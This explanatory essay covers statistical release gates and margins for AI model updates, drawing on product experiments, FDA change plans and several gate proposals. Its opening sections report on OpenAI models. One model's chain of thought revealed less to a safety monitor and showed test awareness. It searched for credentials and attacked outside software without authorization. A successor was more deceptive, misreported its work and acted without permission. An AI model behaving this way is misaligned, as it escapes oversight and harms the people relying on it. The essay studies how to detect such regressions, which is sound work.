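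OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. This reasoning lets an improvement in one area offset a regression in another, as does the French rule that a new railway must be at least as safe overall as an existing one. OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

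The offsetting improvement is less certain because some of the evidence for it came from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and used an automated monitor to flag misbehavior. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gap in severe flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

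Even a test of this size could not support a tight relative margin. If both models had a true rate of 0.135%, the smallest increase that 54,218 separate tasks per model could reliably rule out would be about 0.07 percentage points, or half the original rate. The overall count can also hide changes in opposite directions. Astra received fewer flags in total but more for searching for credentials such as passwords.

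Whether a model is better overall also depends on who designs the tests: GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra ranked in opposite orders on two tests of similar misbehavior. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models attempted extremely difficult hacking exercises, and OpenAI planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute also used difficult hacking exercises, but in a simulation that appeared to give the models internet access. Astra completed an unauthorized attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated.

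### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

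None of these reports gives a rate for either behavior or the threshold for passing. It's also unclear whether OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor or with a fixed ceiling. Suppose GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 2% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra in 3%. The new model would fail a relative margin of 1.2 but be well under a ceiling of 5%.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A release gate that tests only for overstepping could pass a model that gives up at every obstacle, so a developer needs to set limits on both behaviors.

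In this case, the improvement did not outweigh the regression, whereas a few weeks earlier better alignment results had outweighed the loss of monitoring. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard. The decision does fit OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o incident to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions if necessary. Such a judgment can catch problems that nobody has learned to measure, but it leaves the next development team without a number to aim for and users without knowing how large a regression would have passed.

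### Margins in online product experiments

Companies that test changes to websites and apps have published more explicit rules. They compare users who get a new feature with users who don't, and track *guardrail metrics*, which are measures, such as bookings or crashes, that the feature must not make much worse.

Airbnb's system, which the company described in 2021, sends an experiment for review if the measured effect on an important metric is worse than a set threshold. To keep small experiments from passing too easily, the company also requires a standard error of at most 0.8 times the threshold. At that maximum, a change with no true effect has about an 11% chance of going to review, and a change exactly as bad as the threshold has a 50% chance. For its most important metrics, Airbnb also reviews any statistically significant decline. The system flagged about 25 experiments per month,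 and roughly four in five launched after discussion.

With a threshold of 1 point, the candidate in the running example would launch without review, because its measured increase is only 0.6 points and, with a standard error of 0.5 points, is not significant. The same candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. Airbnb's rule is reasonable for choosing which of many experiments to look at more closely, but it is too weak to be the only check on a harmful behavior, since half of the updates whose true increase is exactly at the limit would pass.

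Spotify's approach, which its statisticians described in 2024, is closer to the one in drug trials. A feature should launch only if it significantly improves at least one metric it was meant to improve and passes a non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric. Because a feature has to pass every test, adding guardrails does not make a harmful launch more likely. But each added guardrail makes a good feature more likely to fail a test by chance, so each test needs more power.

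The same problem affects a developer that sets margins for a dozen behaviors. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent on all twelve has only a 28% chance of passing them all:

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

For a good update to have about a 90% chance of passing every test, each test needs a power of about 99.1%. With a 5% behavior rate and a 1-point margin, that requires about 18,000 prompts per model for each behavior instead of 10,000. A developer that doesn't plan for this will reject most of its good updates and may then be tempted to widen the margins.

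Companies' methods for sizing these thresholds suit commercial metrics better than behavior rates. A product team can ask how many lost bookings a new feature is worth, because the company bears the loss and receives the gain. It can also apply a proposed threshold to past experiments, count how many would have gone to review, and adjust the threshold to what its reviewers have time for. With sycophancy, users bear most of the harm, and commercial metrics may even improve. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, did well in its A/B test. Developers can therefore learn from product experiments how to test many limits at once, but not much about how large those limits should be.

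### Change plans for medical AI

The FDA has turned its 2019 idea of approving software updates in advance into a formal procedure. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and the changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release an update that meets the criteria, though it still needs one for other significant changes.

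A plan for software that finds tumors on scans might, for example, allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version loses no more than 2 points of sensitivity on a test set that the company has not used for training. The company cannot widen this margin to pass a disappointing update, because the FDA approved the margin before the update existed. The procedure doesn't supply an anchor for the margin, so someone still has to decide how many missed tumors are acceptable, but a regulator reviews that decision.

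A language model developer could write a similar plan for a year of updates. For the running example, the plan might set a 1-point margin for sycophancy, a 2-point cumulative limit, and rules for changing the prompts or the grader. It would also specify which changes it covers, such as further post-training but not a new base model. The plan would be harder to write than one for a medical device such as a tumor detector, which has one narrow task, because a chatbot has many uses that its developer did not foresee. An outside body would also need to approve the plan, because otherwise the developer could rewrite it at will.

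Companies that build medical products on someone else's language model have less control. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under change as one of six main risks. When the model's provider releases a new version, the product can behave differently even if its own code hasn't changed, and the company may have to reassess a product it had already validated.

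### Fixed pass marks in "Test Before You Deploy"

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release gates for companies that use a language model in their products. The company first writes a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for how the model must behave in its product. It then groups its test prompts by type of risk and checks each group separately, so that a better average can't hide a failure in one area. If a new version of the model breaks a rule, the company reviews that version before adopting it.

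One example is a release gate for an assistant that writes code. At least 95% of its database code has to pass the tests, all of its structured output has to follow the required format, and none of its code may violate security rules. These are fixed pass marks, not margins, because they don't depend on how well the previous version did. A version that falls from 99% to 96% on database code would pass, although its failure rate has quadrupled.

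A limit of zero violations is also stricter in a larger test. The next table shows the chance that a model produces no violations.

| True violation rate | 25 answers | 400 answers | 4,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 96% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 1% | 78% | 2% | practically zero |

If a release gate allows no violations, a model that violates the rules 1% of the time will usually pass a test of 25 answers, while a model that violates them 0.1% of the time will almost always fail a test of 4,000, as perhaps will the version already in use. A company that wants to rule out a violation rate of 1% should state that limit. It then needs about 370 answers without a violation to show that the model meets it, with the usual 2.5% error rate.

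Chishti and colleagues tried their approach by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. They found regressions that an overall score could have hidden, such as models returning empty or wrongly structured output. One function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but some responses varied between runs of the same prompt, so the failure could also have been chance.

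They acknowledge that they used "intuitive thresholds" without statistical calibration. The open problems they list include how to set thresholds according to risk and how to allow for chance. The non-inferiority test is the standard way to allow for chance, but setting thresholds according to risk requires finding an anchor, which better statistics can't provide.

### Release, block or escalate

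*SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes a gate for updates to public-facing models with three verdicts: release, block or escalate. The developer chooses in advance which automated judge will label the answers, runs both versions on a fixed set of safety prompts, and applies an exact paired test. Such a test normally uses only the discordant prompts, where exactly one version fails. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is equally likely to count against either one. In the paired version of the running example, the candidate alone flattered on 74 prompts and the incumbent alone on 50. If the models are equally sycophantic, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, has about a 4% chance.

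Han and colleagues applied the gate to 10 pairs of models with 12 different judges, and it blocked the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Switching to another paired test gave the same result in 95 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered much more. Depending on the pair of models, the gate blocked the update under between 0 and 11 of the 12 judges, so a developer could have got any update through by choosing a different judge.

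They also had five people label 300 cases without knowing the judges' verdicts. The five agreed closely with one another, and comparing their labels with the verdicts showed that some judges were "stable-but-uninformative". For instance, a judge that labels nearly every answer safe gives consistent results but will never block an update. A developer therefore has to check its judge against human labels before relying on any margin, and should commit to a judge when it sets the margin.

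In its usual form, an exact test only tests whether the two versions differ at all, so it doesn't supply a margin. The three verdicts work better with a confidence interval and a margin. The developer releases the candidate if the whole interval is below the margin, blocks it if the whole interval is above the margin, and escalates if the margin lies inside the interval. The table applies this rule to the running example, with the strictest panelist's limit of 0.25 points as one of the margins.

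| Test | Interval for the regression | Margin of 0.25 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 separate prompts per model | −0.4 to 1.6 points | escalate | escalate | release |
| 4,000 shared prompts | 0.1 to 1.1 points | escalate | escalate | release |
| 40,000 separate prompts per model | 0.3 to 0.9 points | block | release | release |

Escalation distinguishes a candidate that is probably too sycophantic from one that the developer has not tested enough. The developer can run more prompts in the second case, but has to plan for this in advance, because testing a candidate repeatedly until it passes raises the chance of wrongly passing it.

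Two other proposals address how to handle such unresolved cases. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) covers systems that look up documents before answering. The company assigns each measure to one of three modes: observe, review or block. Missing evidence can lead to a manual review but never to a release. A single test item that fails a blocking measure stops the whole release. This rule may suit leaks of personal data, but for sycophancy it would block even the incumbent in the running example, which fails 200 items.

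*R-BED* (2026) ties the response to the severity of the consequences. After a serious harm, the default is to stop the system until someone has reviewed it, while repeated near misses call for a fix. Permission to deploy expires no later than the evidence behind it. Having more cases than the reviewers can handle is also a reason to escalate.

The people who review an escalated candidate already know its results, so they face the same temptation as a developer that picks its margin after the test. Before testing, the developer should therefore write down who will decide, what further evidence would justify a release, and that the incumbent stays in place until the reviewers have that evidence.
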